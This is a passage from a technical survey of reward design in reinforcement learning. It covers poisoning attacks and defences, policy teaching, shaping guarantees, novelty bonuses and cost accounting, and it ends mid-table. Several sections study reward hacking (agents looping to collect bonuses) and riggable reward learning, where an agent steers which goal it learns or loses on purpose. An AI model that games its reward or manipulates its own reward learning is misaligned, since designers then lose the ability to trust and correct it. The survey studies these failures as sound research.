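Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, extend the analysis to changes in where actions lead, which makes the problem non-convex in general. They also study agents that learn as they go, where the changes add up over time. If only the rewards for non-target actions are changed, the average change per step shrinks towards zero as the agent settles on the target policy.

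This difference also matters to an honest teacher. Suppose the agent in the one-state example chooses a 20 times and b 980 times. A penalty of 0.7 on a would total 14, while a bonus of 0.7 on b would total 686. Zhang and Parkes' teacher can only give bonuses, so its total grows each time the agent makes the desired choice.

Researchers have also designed agents to withstand such tampering, as in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The smallest change leaves at least one alternative exactly ε worse than the target, and an agent could use that gap as a sign of tampering. Suppose an agent sees rewards of 0.65 for a and 0.75 for b, and suspects an attacker who uses a margin of 0.1 and minimizes the largest change. Choosing a loses 0.1 if there was no tampering. But if there was, the original reward for a may have been far higher than the one for b, so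 choosing b could lose much more. To limit its worst possible loss, the agent should choose a.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) concerns linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features. An attacker limited to such rewards cannot make an agent adopt certain policies. For example, two actions with the same features have the same reward and transition probabilities, so no reward of this kind can make an agent prefer one to the other.

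### When any acceptable policy will do

A teacher often wants the best behaviour a limited budget can buy, rather than one particular policy. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes give the example of parents who want their child to come home from school, preferably without stopping at the park. Finding the best behaviour within the budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, because it includes the knapsack problem, where a person chooses the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Here, the items are changes in behaviour and the weights are the bonuses they require. When the agent's rewards were known, Zhang and Parkes' program took about 20 seconds for 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for 20.

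Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, start with a designer who wants the agent to avoid certain actions in certain states, perhaps because they are unsafe. Any policy that avoids these actions is *admissible*. The original reward R is also the task reward, so the designer wants good performance under R as well as a small change. The problem is to minimize

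‖R̂ − R‖ − λρ(π),

where ρ(π) is the task performance of the agent's policy and λ sets how much performance matters. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

The constraint requires every deterministic policy that scores within ε of the best under R̂ to be admissible, since a real agent may stop slightly short of the best policy. In the one-state example, an agent that accepts only losses below 0.1 must choose b when the rewards are 0.65 for a and 0.75 for b. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.2 could still choose a, so the designer would need a larger margin.

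The required change can be much smaller when more policies are admissible. Suppose the rewards are 1.0 for a, 0.8 for c and 0.4 for b, and only a is inadmissible. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest change that makes the agent choose c has size 0.21, compared with 0.51 for b.

In this example, it is easy to identify the policy that needs the smallest change of reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is also easy whenever the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately and promote the admissible action with the highest original reward.

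In general, though, the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and even a rough answer is hard to find. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of

√( (|S| · |A|)^(1−p) )

of the lowest cost, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and p is any fixed number between 0 and 1. For 400 state-action pairs and a small p, this factor is close to 20. The difficulty lies in choosing the policy. Once the designer has picked one, an efficient algorithm can find a reward that leads the agent to it at close to the lowest cost.

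The proposed algorithm uses local search. It starts with the admissible policy that performs best at the task, then forbids one of the actions that policy takes and finds the best policy that remains. If the new policy gives a better balance between a small reward change and good performance, the algorithm keeps it and repeats the process. The table compares the algorithm's scores with those of two simpler methods in three small grid-like worlds. Lower scores are better.

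| World | Best-performing admissible policy | Policy whose actions lose the least long-run value | Local search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path beside a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action that could be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass to be avoided | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second world, the agent can go to a goal worth 10 or one worth 5, but the action that leads to a third goal, worth 50, is inadmissible. Local search chose the goal worth 5 because getting the agent to go there took a smaller change of reward. In the cliff world, the agent following the policy in the middle column only moved back and forth between the start and the cell below it. Minimizing the change of reward alone can thus produce an agent that is safe but useless, which is why the objective also includes task performance. Banihashem and colleagues didn't compare local search with the true optimum,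 so the results don't show how far from optimal its solutions are.

### Incentive design as a bilevel problem

Researchers also treat incentive design as bilevel reinforcement learning. A leader sets the incentives, a follower learns the best policy under those incentives, and the leader adjusts them based on the result. In *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, the two levels can differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and discount factors. Like the parents in Zhang and Parkes' example, the leader doesn't need a target policy.

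This approach often assumes a follower whose policy stays slightly random, so its behaviour changes smoothly with the incentives. Suppose the follower gets 1.0 for a and 0.4 for b, and the leader gains 1 whenever the follower chooses b but has to pay a bonus x each time. If the follower's bonus for randomness has weight 0.1, it chooses b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.6)/0.1)).

With a bonus of 0.9, the follower chooses b 95% of the time, but the leader keeps only about 0.10 per choice on average. The leader does best with a bonus of about 0.68, which earns it 0.22 per choice even though the follower chooses b only 69% of the time. A leader who cares about profit may therefore accept a follower who often chooses something else, whereas policy teaching requires the target policy to be better for the follower than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

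Finding the best incentives can take many samples. In the paper's bound for its sampling-based algorithm, halving the allowed error requires about 11 times as many. This matters when each sample is an interaction with a real customer or employee.

### Low cost or fast learning?

Ma and colleagues distinguish reward shaping, which is meant to speed up learning of the same optimal policy, from poisoning, which is meant to lead to a different one with the smallest possible change.

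The corridor shows how much these goals can differ. Suppose the target is "always right" and the required margin is 0.08. The smallest long-run gap under the task reward is 0.081, so the reward already meets this requirement and the smallest change is zero. But a Q-learner still has to carry the exit reward back one cell per episode. Shaping with the optimal values removes this delay. It lowers the exit reward from 1 to 0 but leaves every long-run gap unchanged, so for policy teaching it is a large change with no benefit.

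Margin and speed are more closely related when there is only one state. The table uses the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and shows how many exact policy-gradient updates of step size 1 an agent needs to go from choosing at random to choosing b 95% of the time.

| Margin | New rewards for a and b | Largest change | Updates needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.35 | about 250 |
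| 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.55 | about 50 |
| 1 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.8 | about 25 |
| 2 | −0.3 and 1.7 | 1.3 | about 12 |

A designer who wants both a small reward change and fast learning can limit one and optimize the other. For example, if no reward changes by more than 0.5, the margin can be 0.4 and the agent needs about 60 updates.

With more states, the designer also needs a measure of speed, such as an informativeness score. Devidze's EXPRD method limits the size of each reward but doesn't penalize changes within those limits. A designer could add a penalty by subtracting a multiple of ‖R̂ − R‖ from EXPRD's score. The score would still be concave, so standard solvers could find the best reward for a given target policy and set of states.

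A larger penalty can reduce the total change to the agent's rewards, because the agent learns faster. Suppose the teacher only penalizes a, and the penalty applies each time the agent chooses a. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.7, and the agent chooses a about 39 times before it reaches 95%, for a total penalty of about 27. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1.6, but the agent chooses a only about 4 times, for a total of about 6. If the teacher instead gives bonuses for b, it keeps giving them after the agent has learned, so a larger margin eventually leads to a larger total change.

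## Does a reward tuned for speed keep the behaviour the designer wanted?

A reward tuned for speed keeps the behaviour the designer wanted if the method includes a safeguard for it. Potential-based shaping and EXPRD limit which rewards the outer level may choose. LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI allow a much wider range of rewards and then measure the agent's task return. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) multiplies the extra reward by a factor that falls steadily to zero, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone.

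| Protection | What it guarantees | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential-based form | The optimal policies stay the same, whatever the potential | A bounded potential, set to 0 where an episode ends |
| Constraints (EXPRD) | A chosen optimal policy stays optimal, by a margin | A known optimal policy and known transition probabilities |
| Evaluation on the task reward (LIRPG, BiPaRS, BARFI) | Nothing about the policies that are optimal under the learned reward | A test long enough for any harm to show |
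| Fading the extra reward out (PIES) | The final stage of training uses only the task reward | Enough training left to unlearn bad habits |

Potential-based shaping's guarantee holds in any environment, but EXPRD's constraints depend on the transition probabilities of a particular environment, so a designer has to check them again if the environment changes.

LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI have no such theorem. Experiments are the only evidence that an agent that does well on their learned rewards also does well at the task. For example, BARFI scored well even with misleading hints.

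### A bonus that keeps the agent in the corridor

Suppose a designer wants the agent to leave cell 1 of the three-cell corridor, and adds a bonus b each time it enters cell 2. The bonus helps at first, because a Q-learner's entry for going right in cell 1 becomes positive the first time it makes that move. With the task reward alone, the entry became positive only on the third walk to the exit.

But the agent can also enter cell 2 from cell 3. If it steps left from cell 3, comes back and repeats this forever, its bonuses are worth

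b + 0.9²b + 0.9⁴b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19.

Leaving is worth 1, so if b is above 0.19, a fully trained agent never leaves and its task return is 0. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount a similar failure, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

The table shows how three outer objectives rate the bonus. For the one-update column, the agent initially goes left in cell 1 with probability 0.9 and chooses either action with equal probability in the other two cells, which gives a task return of 0.182. It then takes one exact policy-gradient step of size 1. The last column is the informativeness score for an agent that considers only immediate rewards.

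| Bonus b | Task return after one update | Task return after full training | Informativeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.81 | −0.252 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.81 | −0.171 |
| 0.3 | 0.228 | 0 | −0.171 |

Only the return after full training shows that the bonus is harmful. The harmful bonus scores highest under the one-update objective because this agent's main weakness is in cell 1. It also has a higher informativeness score than the plain task reward.

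LIRPG might still correct the mistake, since it keeps revising its reward. Once the agent chooses at random in all three cells, one update with a bonus of 0.3 gives a task return of 0.438, compared with 0.463 without the bonus, so the outer level can now raise the return by lowering the bonus. This works only while the agent still sometimes reaches the exit, because the meta-gradient is 0 without any task reward.

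Lifetime return also reveals the problem if the lifetime continues long enough after the agent starts circling. Because BARFI tunes the learner's discount factor, it could instead keep the bonus and lower the discount factor. With a bonus of 0.3, circling is worth more than leaving only if the discount factor is above about 0.84.

EXPRD's constraints would rule out the bonus at any positive b, unless the reward also penalized the agent for turning back. Potential-based shaping adds that penalty automatically. If cell 2 has a potential of 1/3 and the other cells have 0, the agent gets 0.3 for entering cell 2 and loses 1/3 when it leaves one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to exactly 0.3, so the agent gains nothing from a loop.

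If the bonus is faded out, leaving becomes the best choice again once b drops below 0.19. A Q-learner that has already tried the exit should switch quickly. A policy-gradient learner that has almost stopped going right in cell 3 may take much longer, because it rarely collects the reward that would change its behaviour.

### When several policies are equally good

When b is exactly 0.19, leaving and circling are worth the same to the agent, so the designer's problem has no definite answer until someone specifies which policy the agent will choose. The task return for this bonus is 0.81 under an *optimistic* formulation, where the agent picks whichever of its optimal policies is best for the outer level, and 0 under a pessimistic one, where it picks the worst of them.

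In the extreme case, the training reward is 0 everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, including "always right", so this reward counts as perfect under an optimistic formulation. But a learner given this reward has nothing to learn from and keeps its initial policy.

Penalty methods can have this flaw. If the training reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, so the penalty is zero and the method can optimize the policy directly for the task. It then returns an excellent policy with a reward from which no agent could have learned it. Adding a small bonus for randomness to the inner problem removes the ties between policies, because the regularized problem usually has only one solution.

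*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* gradually removes this regularization during the search and shows that the policy in the limit is the most random of the optimal ones, with randomness counting more in states the agent visits more often. Under a reward of 0 every policy is optimal, so in a corridor that restarts after each exit, this rule selects a coin flip in every cell. That policy's discounted task return is about 0.43 per run, so the rule would not rate a reward of 0 as perfect. But a real learner may settle on a different optimal policy.

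A more direct remedy is to require a margin, as EXPRD and policy teaching both do. If the designer requires leaving at once to be at least 0.05 better than going back once and then leaving, b can be at most 0.14. Gupta and colleagues instead avoid the question by defining the inner result as whatever their chosen algorithm converges to. This definition matches what the designer will observe, but the result then depends on that algorithm.

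### What a test on the task reward can miss

The outer level usually stops inner training early to save time. After only a few updates, an agent with the harmful bonus may do better at the task than an agent without it, then start circling later. Similarly, in Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for a 25,000-step lifetime kept the agent eating bait after that lifetime was over. A designer who plans to train for longer than the outer level did should either test the reward for the full planned length or switch to the task reward at the end.

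A reward that passed the test can also fail when the learner changes. The largest safe bonus in the corridor is 1 − γ², which is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.0975 for γ = 0.95. A bonus of 0.1 is therefore harmless to an agent with γ = 0.9 but keeps one with γ = 0.95 circling forever. Hu and colleagues successfully reused BiPaRS's weights to train new policies, but on the same task, so their test gives little evidence about other settings. Changing the environment can also make a helpful reward harmful, as happened when Metoyer added one free action.

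The last gap is that the task reward itself may be wrong. Suppose the designer wants the agent to leave, but the task reward mistakenly includes 0.3 for each entry into cell 2. From cell 1, leaving has a task return of 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11, while circling has 0.3/0.19 = 1.58. A perfect outer level will then search for the training reward that teaches circling fastest. With a slower reward, the agent might not have discovered the loop during training. Policy invariance doesn't help, because it keeps circling optimal.

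*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the risk from a misspecified reward. One is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping its policy close to a base policy. Tuning a reward for speed tends to counteract this limit, because the agent gets better at the mistaken objective within the same training budget. The other is to keep revising the reward as the agent interacts with the designer, which is also risky.

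### Learning the reward while acting on it

If the agent's actions affect what it learns about its reward, it may have an incentive to steer that learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor, and the child adopts the goal named by whichever parent it asks first.

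They define a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function after a complete history of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent merely discovers. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is the history, R is a reward function and the sum runs over environments. The process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

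The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child knows. If the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each goal is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child's choice of parent still decides its goal whenever the parents would disagree.

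An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the rewards. The average over the two reward functions is the same either way, but the agent earns more by swapping them and losing on purpose, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

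Every uninfluenceable reward-learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same average behaviour as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments. The uninfluenceable process may use mixtures of the original reward functions.

A riggable process can make the agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet judged by either reward function alone, asking the father would be better. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy makes one.

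A designer can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward as what the agent *would* have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a 4 by 3 grid, where the agent could visit either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

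| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, under the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

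In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes straight for the money, because until it asks, it counts half of the banker reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

The counterfactual agent needs to know or estimate what would have happened under the default policy. The advice to keep revising the reward also conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' warning that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

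Most bilevel methods avoid this problem because their task reward is fixed, so the learner cannot change how the outer level evaluates it. An ordinary learner also doesn't plan around future changes to its training reward. The problem arises when the system also learns the task reward from people while the agent acts, and the agent can anticipate how its behaviour will affect their feedback.

### Making novelty bonuses safe

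The potential-based theorem covers functions of the state, but a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. Such a bonus can distract an agent from its task, as when an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things stays in front of a screen of flashing random images. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a conversion called PBIM that removes the long-run incentive. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual, until the last step of the episode, step N − 1. It then gets no new bonus and pays back

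F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ.

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discount on the final adjustment, so the discounted bonuses and adjustment sum to zero over the episode. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the adjustment will cancel any bonuses it receives from then on. The rest of the adjustment comes from bonuses received before t and is the same for every action, so the optimal policies don't change.

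The proof requires that the episode ends and that no bonus depends on later actions. Without a time limit, PBIM would not stop an agent from circling in the corridor forever, because the agent would never reach the last step. The second condition excludes bonuses for *empowerment*, which reward states according to what the agent could do from there.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which cancels each bonus exactly once, at any time from when the agent receives it to the end of the episode. With a delay of one step, the converted bonus is F_t − F_{t−1}/γ for most of the episode. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that satisfies the paper's condition for preserving the optimal policies.

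In one test, a PPO agent had 640 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid. The bonus for each state shrank with every visit during the episode. The table shows the results at the largest bonus tested and γ = 0.995, the settings at which the plain bonus conflicted with the task most often. The three converted bonuses also have the average bonus subtracted.

| Extra reward | Training steps until the agent solves the task reliably | Steps per episode afterwards |
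| --- | --- | --- |
| None | did not solve it in 10 million | – |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, 10-step delay | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

So the conversions sped up learning and improved the final behaviour here. However, PBIM did not solve the task without subtracting the average bonus. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, the plain bonus took 1.46 million steps and PBIM took 1.67 million. The researchers' explanation is that the agent can learn that the bonus is worthless before it has finished using it to explore.

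These conversions work poorly in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 received 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 232 on the last step. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes, and the agent never scored. GRM worked best with a one-step delay but still did significantly worse than the plain novelty bonus. PIES, with a bonus that faded to zero halfway through training, did well at first, but its performance fell rapidly near the halfway point and never recovered.

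Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where it would alter which actions look best. It computes

Ω = V(s) − Q(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F,

where V and Q are task values, V_I is the value of future bonuses and F is the current bonus. If an action is worse for the task than the policy's average and Ω is negative, ADOPS adds Ω to the bonus and subtracts a tiny amount more. If the action is at least as good as average and Ω is positive, ADOPS adds Ω.

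With optimal values, the correction does what the designer of the corridor bonus would want. When b = 0.3, Ω for turning back from cell 3 is 1 − 0.81 − 0.3 = −0.11, so the bonus falls to just under 0.19, the largest it can be without making circling worthwhile. Going left in cell 2 also gets a penalty of about 0.1. For leaving cell 1, Ω is 0 and the agent keeps the whole bonus. A potential could not achieve this, because it would have to take the bonus back later.

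Since the optimal values are unknown, the practical version uses the values of the current policy. If the agent always circles, this version raises the reward for the exit from 1 to 1.58, which makes leaving only as good as circling. If the agent leaves even occasionally, leaving becomes strictly better. The theorem therefore assumes that learning never settles on a policy where changing one action would at first make no difference to the return, but would improve it once the agent starts taking that action. This assumption is reasonable for a learner that keeps exploring. The proof also assumes accurate value estimates.

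Those estimates are poor early in training, so one variant, ADOPES, phases in the correction. ADOPES scored significantly higher than the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge (p = 0.038), and every version of ADOPS beat PIES. The main comparisons used 20 runs per method, but all in one game.

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling bonuses at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned about the world is still useful in the next one. Their history-based potentials avoid this cancellation. A potential that is bounded and never decreases must eventually level off, after which it can give any policy only a tiny advantage. They prove that, for any tolerance ε, the best policy for the shaped reward loses less than ε in task return after some point in training, though the theorem doesn't identify that point.

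They tested the idea on Mountain Car with PPO and ten seeds. The car has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope, and it loses 1 point of reward for every step. When they rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the car got further early on but then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the task but didn't help learning. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

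Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, protect the behaviour the designer wanted by constraining the policy. Their method, EIPO, trains an agent on task reward plus a novelty bonus and requires it to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. That maximum is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the two. If the agent with the bonus earns less task reward, EIPO raises the weight on the task reward. HEPO later used the same rule but compared the agent with a policy trained only on the hint.

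The guarantee does not hold for the approximation. If neither policy leaves the corridor, both have a task return of 0, so the constraint holds. EIPO also assumes that the two policies behave similarly, because it uses the experience of one to evaluate the other.

EIPO still worked well across 61 Atari games. It had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained only on the task reward, compared with 49% for the original novelty bonus at a fixed weight. It had a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. Unlike PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, this fading bonus did better overall than the fixed-weight one, probably because most Atari games don't require a novelty bonus throughout training. EIPO's gains were less consistent with another kind of novelty bonus.

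### When the proofs meet deep learning

Deep learning systems that reuse stored experience can lose the guarantee if the potential changes during training. The terms cancel only if the shaping reward is

γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where Φ_k is the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{k+1} the one in force when it arrives in s′. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing only one of the two terms later. Suppose the potential of cell 2 was 1 when the agent stored its moves and is now 2, with 0 everywhere else. If the system updates the arrival term but not the departure term, entering cell 2 pays 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and leaving it costs 1. The agent then gains 0.9 on every loop after discounting, so circling from cell 3 is worth about 4.7. If the system recomputes both terms with the new potential, a loop earns nothing.

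Even then, the theorems describe the best policies for the shaped problem and don't show that a neural network will find those policies while its targets keep changing.

Clipping rewards can also stop the bonuses from cancelling out. If a system limits every reward to between −1 and 1, as many Atari agents do, PBIM's final deduction of 232 shrinks to 1, and the agent keeps almost all of its bonuses.

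If a potential Φ depends on the learner itself, through its network weights, current policy or memory contents, Bahrpeyma explains that any guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes them. That guarantee doesn't ensure that the optimal policies of the original task stay the same. The simplest theorem therefore doesn't cover bilevel methods that keep tuning a potential to the learner's progress, even though this tuning is what makes the potential useful. Freezing the potential before training a new agent, as Zou and colleagues did in some of their tests, restores the original guarantee.

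## Is learning still faster once the cost of finding the reward is counted?

Whether learning is still faster depends mainly on how many agents will use the reward. Finding a reward by search can take a hundred training runs, so the reward has to help many agents before it saves any experience overall. A method that tunes the reward while a single agent learns has to save more experience during that agent's training than the tuning uses.

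Papers usually show learning speed with a curve that plots task return against the agent's steps or episodes. Some instead report how many episodes an agent needs to reach a set score. Both measures depend on which steps the researchers count.

BiPaRS, for example, needs a second batch of experience in each round to adjust its weights. Hu and colleagues report 1.2 million training steps for each cartpole run but don't say whether this includes the second batches. If it doesn't, and the two batches are equally large, each run takes 2.4 million steps. An agent that seems to reach some score after 400,000 steps would then need 800,000, and plain PPO would be faster if it reached that score in 700,000.

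A smaller second batch would make the meta-gradient less accurate. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested LIRPG's scheme in a small tabular problem. The estimated meta-gradients improved with more samples and got worse with more inner updates. An outer level that covers more inner updates may therefore need more experience each time it changes the reward.

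BARFI avoids most of the new data collection by training the inner level on stored episodes. Before each change of reward, it collects three new episodes and adds them to the store. However, it needs more computation. Gupta and colleagues used about 15 to 16 CPU-years for all their experiments, where one CPU-year is a single processor thread running for a year. That total combines BARFI with the baselines, and tuning with the final runs.

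Search methods train an agent on each candidate reward and discard most of those agents. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) searches for rewards for walking robots and traffic signals, trying 72 for each robot task and 128 for each traffic task. It plots the best score so far against the number of rewards tried, which shows how many the search needed to reach a given score. The learning curves for the selected rewards start again from zero, so they leave out the training done during the search.

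| Method | Experience spent on finding the reward | Computing | What the designer supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIRPG | None beyond the agent's own training | An extra gradient at each update | Task reward |
| BiPaRS | A second batch in each round, size not reported | Running time and memory use not reported | Task reward and a hint |
| BARFI | Little, because it reuses stored episodes | 15–16 CPU-years for all experiments, about 1 GB of memory per thread | Task reward and a hint |
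| Lifetime reward | 200,000 reward updates, with 64 lifetimes in parallel | Gradients through five policy updates | A family of related tasks |
| EXPRD | None if the designer knows the environment | 230 concave problems to choose five cells | An optimal policy and the transition probabilities |
| Eureka | 80 training runs per search, five searches per task | 80 reward functions from GPT-4 per search | Simulator code and a task score |
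| *Beyond Scripted Search* | 72 or 128 training runs per task | 57,600 rounds of PPO per robot task | A task score |

Bahrpeyma rates the overhead of bilevel methods as high and the overhead of methods based on language models as very high. These ratings are his own judgement, because the studies don't report a standard measure of overhead.

### The cost of tuning

The outer level also has its own settings. BARFI has ten settings that its simplest baseline lacks, including two outer step sizes. The best step size for the reward's parameters was 0.001 on CartPole and 0.0625 on MountainCar, although the two tasks also used different state features. For the other eight settings, Gupta and colleagues list values that allow 51,840 combinations. They don't report how many they tried, but they say BARFI usually works well over a range of values.

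For LIRPG on Atari, the learning curve shows only 50 million steps, but searching up to 24 settings per game could take 1.2 billion if each setting got one full run. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists the need for careful tuning among LIRPG's difficulties. The search may take fewer steps when one setting works for several tasks, as it did for the five MuJoCo bodies.

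### How many learners does it take to break even?

Suppose finding a reward takes C environment steps and each new learner then needs S fewer steps. After n learners the net saving is nS − C steps, so finding the reward reduces the total number of steps once n is larger than C/S.

In Devidze's ROOM results, an agent trained with the task reward needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the full return. EXPRD needs an optimal policy to design a reward, so suppose the teacher gets one by training one agent for that long.

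| Reward | Episodes to reach 95% | Saved per learner | C/S | Learners needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXPRD, same five subgoals as the handmade reward | 14,252 | 6,318 | 3.26 | 4 |
| EXPRD, three cells it chose | 1,514 | 19,056 | 1.08 | 2 |
| EXPRD, five cells it chose | 822 | 19,748 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Shaping with V∗ | 15 | 20,555 | 1.001 | 2 |

Solving the task once takes about as many episodes as each later learner saves, so the better rewards break even with the second learner. The teacher probably needs more episodes than this, because an agent at 95% of the full return may not have an optimal policy. If it needs twice as many, EXPRD's five-cell reward breaks even with the third learner. Lowering the target score has a larger effect. If 25% of the full return is good enough, that reward saves each learner only 1,651 episodes and needs 13 learners to break even.

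Finding a reward usually takes much more training than it saves a single learner. If a search trains K agents for a full run each, and the reward it finds saves each later agent a fraction f of a run, it takes K/f later agents to offset the search. If the reward halves training time, one Eureka search would take 160 later agents to offset. The searches in *Beyond Scripted Search* would take 144 for a robot task and 256 for a traffic task. These numbers are only illustrative, because both projects mainly aim for better final behaviour rather than faster learning. A long search can be worthwhile even for one agent if the reward lets it learn an otherwise impossible task.

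Some searches use so little environment experience that they are worthwhile even for the first agent trained with the reward they find. On DoorKey-8×8, agents with the reward that a language model had repaired did far better than agents that spent the same total number of episodes with no extra reward. This comparison doesn't count the resources used to run or train the language model.

Hu and colleagues showed that new agents learn much faster with weights from an earlier BiPaRS run, but they report the saving only as a curve. If each new agent saved 300,000 steps, four agents would make up for the 1.2 million steps of the first run. If the second batches doubled the number of steps in that run, it would take eight agents.

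All these sums assume that the saving stays the same for later learners. It can shrink, or become a loss, when the new learner or environment differs from the one used to find the reward.

### Solving the task before teaching it

One objection to EXPRD and shaping with V∗ is that they are circular, since the designer must already have a solution to the task the agent is supposed to learn. The break-even sum doesn't resolve this objection because it compares the designed reward only with the task reward. If a new agent can copy the teacher's policy, it needs no training, so the designed reward never makes up for the effort of finding it.

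One reply is that some learners can't copy the policy. A trainee surgeon has to practise, even if the simulator contains a perfect controller. This is a good reason to study the problem, but Devidze tested the rewards only on computer agents. A test with people would need to compare rewards with demonstrations and spoken advice, which a teacher who knows the solution could give instead. The evidence is better for computer agents that represent the world differently from the teacher, as in the LINEK tests.

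A designer can also solve a simpler version of the task, as Devidze and colleagues did when they grouped states in LINEK. Bahrpeyma describes two earlier examples. Marthi (2007) computed shaping rewards from an abstract version of the task, and Grześ and Kudenko (2010) learned the values of abstract states during training.

Suppose a teacher divides a corridor of 100 cells into ten equal blocks, solves the ten-block version, and gives every cell its block's value as a potential. The shaping reward is then the same in both directions inside a block, but higher for moving right, towards the exit, at each border. Useful values have to spread back only ten cells, in all the blocks at once, so the agent needs roughly ten walks to the exit instead of 100. This works because the blocks preserve the direction to the exit, but a poor grouping could hide a wall or a missing key.

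The third reply is that an approximate solution may be enough. In ROOM, even the values computed from the flawed handmade reward were useful as a potential. Computing them required a model of the grid, but not an optimal policy for the task.

Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimates as the potential, so they need no outside solution. According to Bahrpeyma, they prove convergence for table-based learners and report faster training across the Atari games. This is the strongest evidence against the circularity objection for potentials. However, the estimates shape the rewards that the agent uses to improve those same estimates, and Bahrpeyma found no general conditions under which this loop stays stable with neural networks and stored experience.

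An approximate solution is riskier for EXPRD than for a potential, because EXPRD's constraints favour the teacher's policy, so the agent learns that policy's mistakes too.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main papers differ in the size of their tests and in what they leave out.

| Method | Largest test | Runs per method | A useful comparison that is missing |
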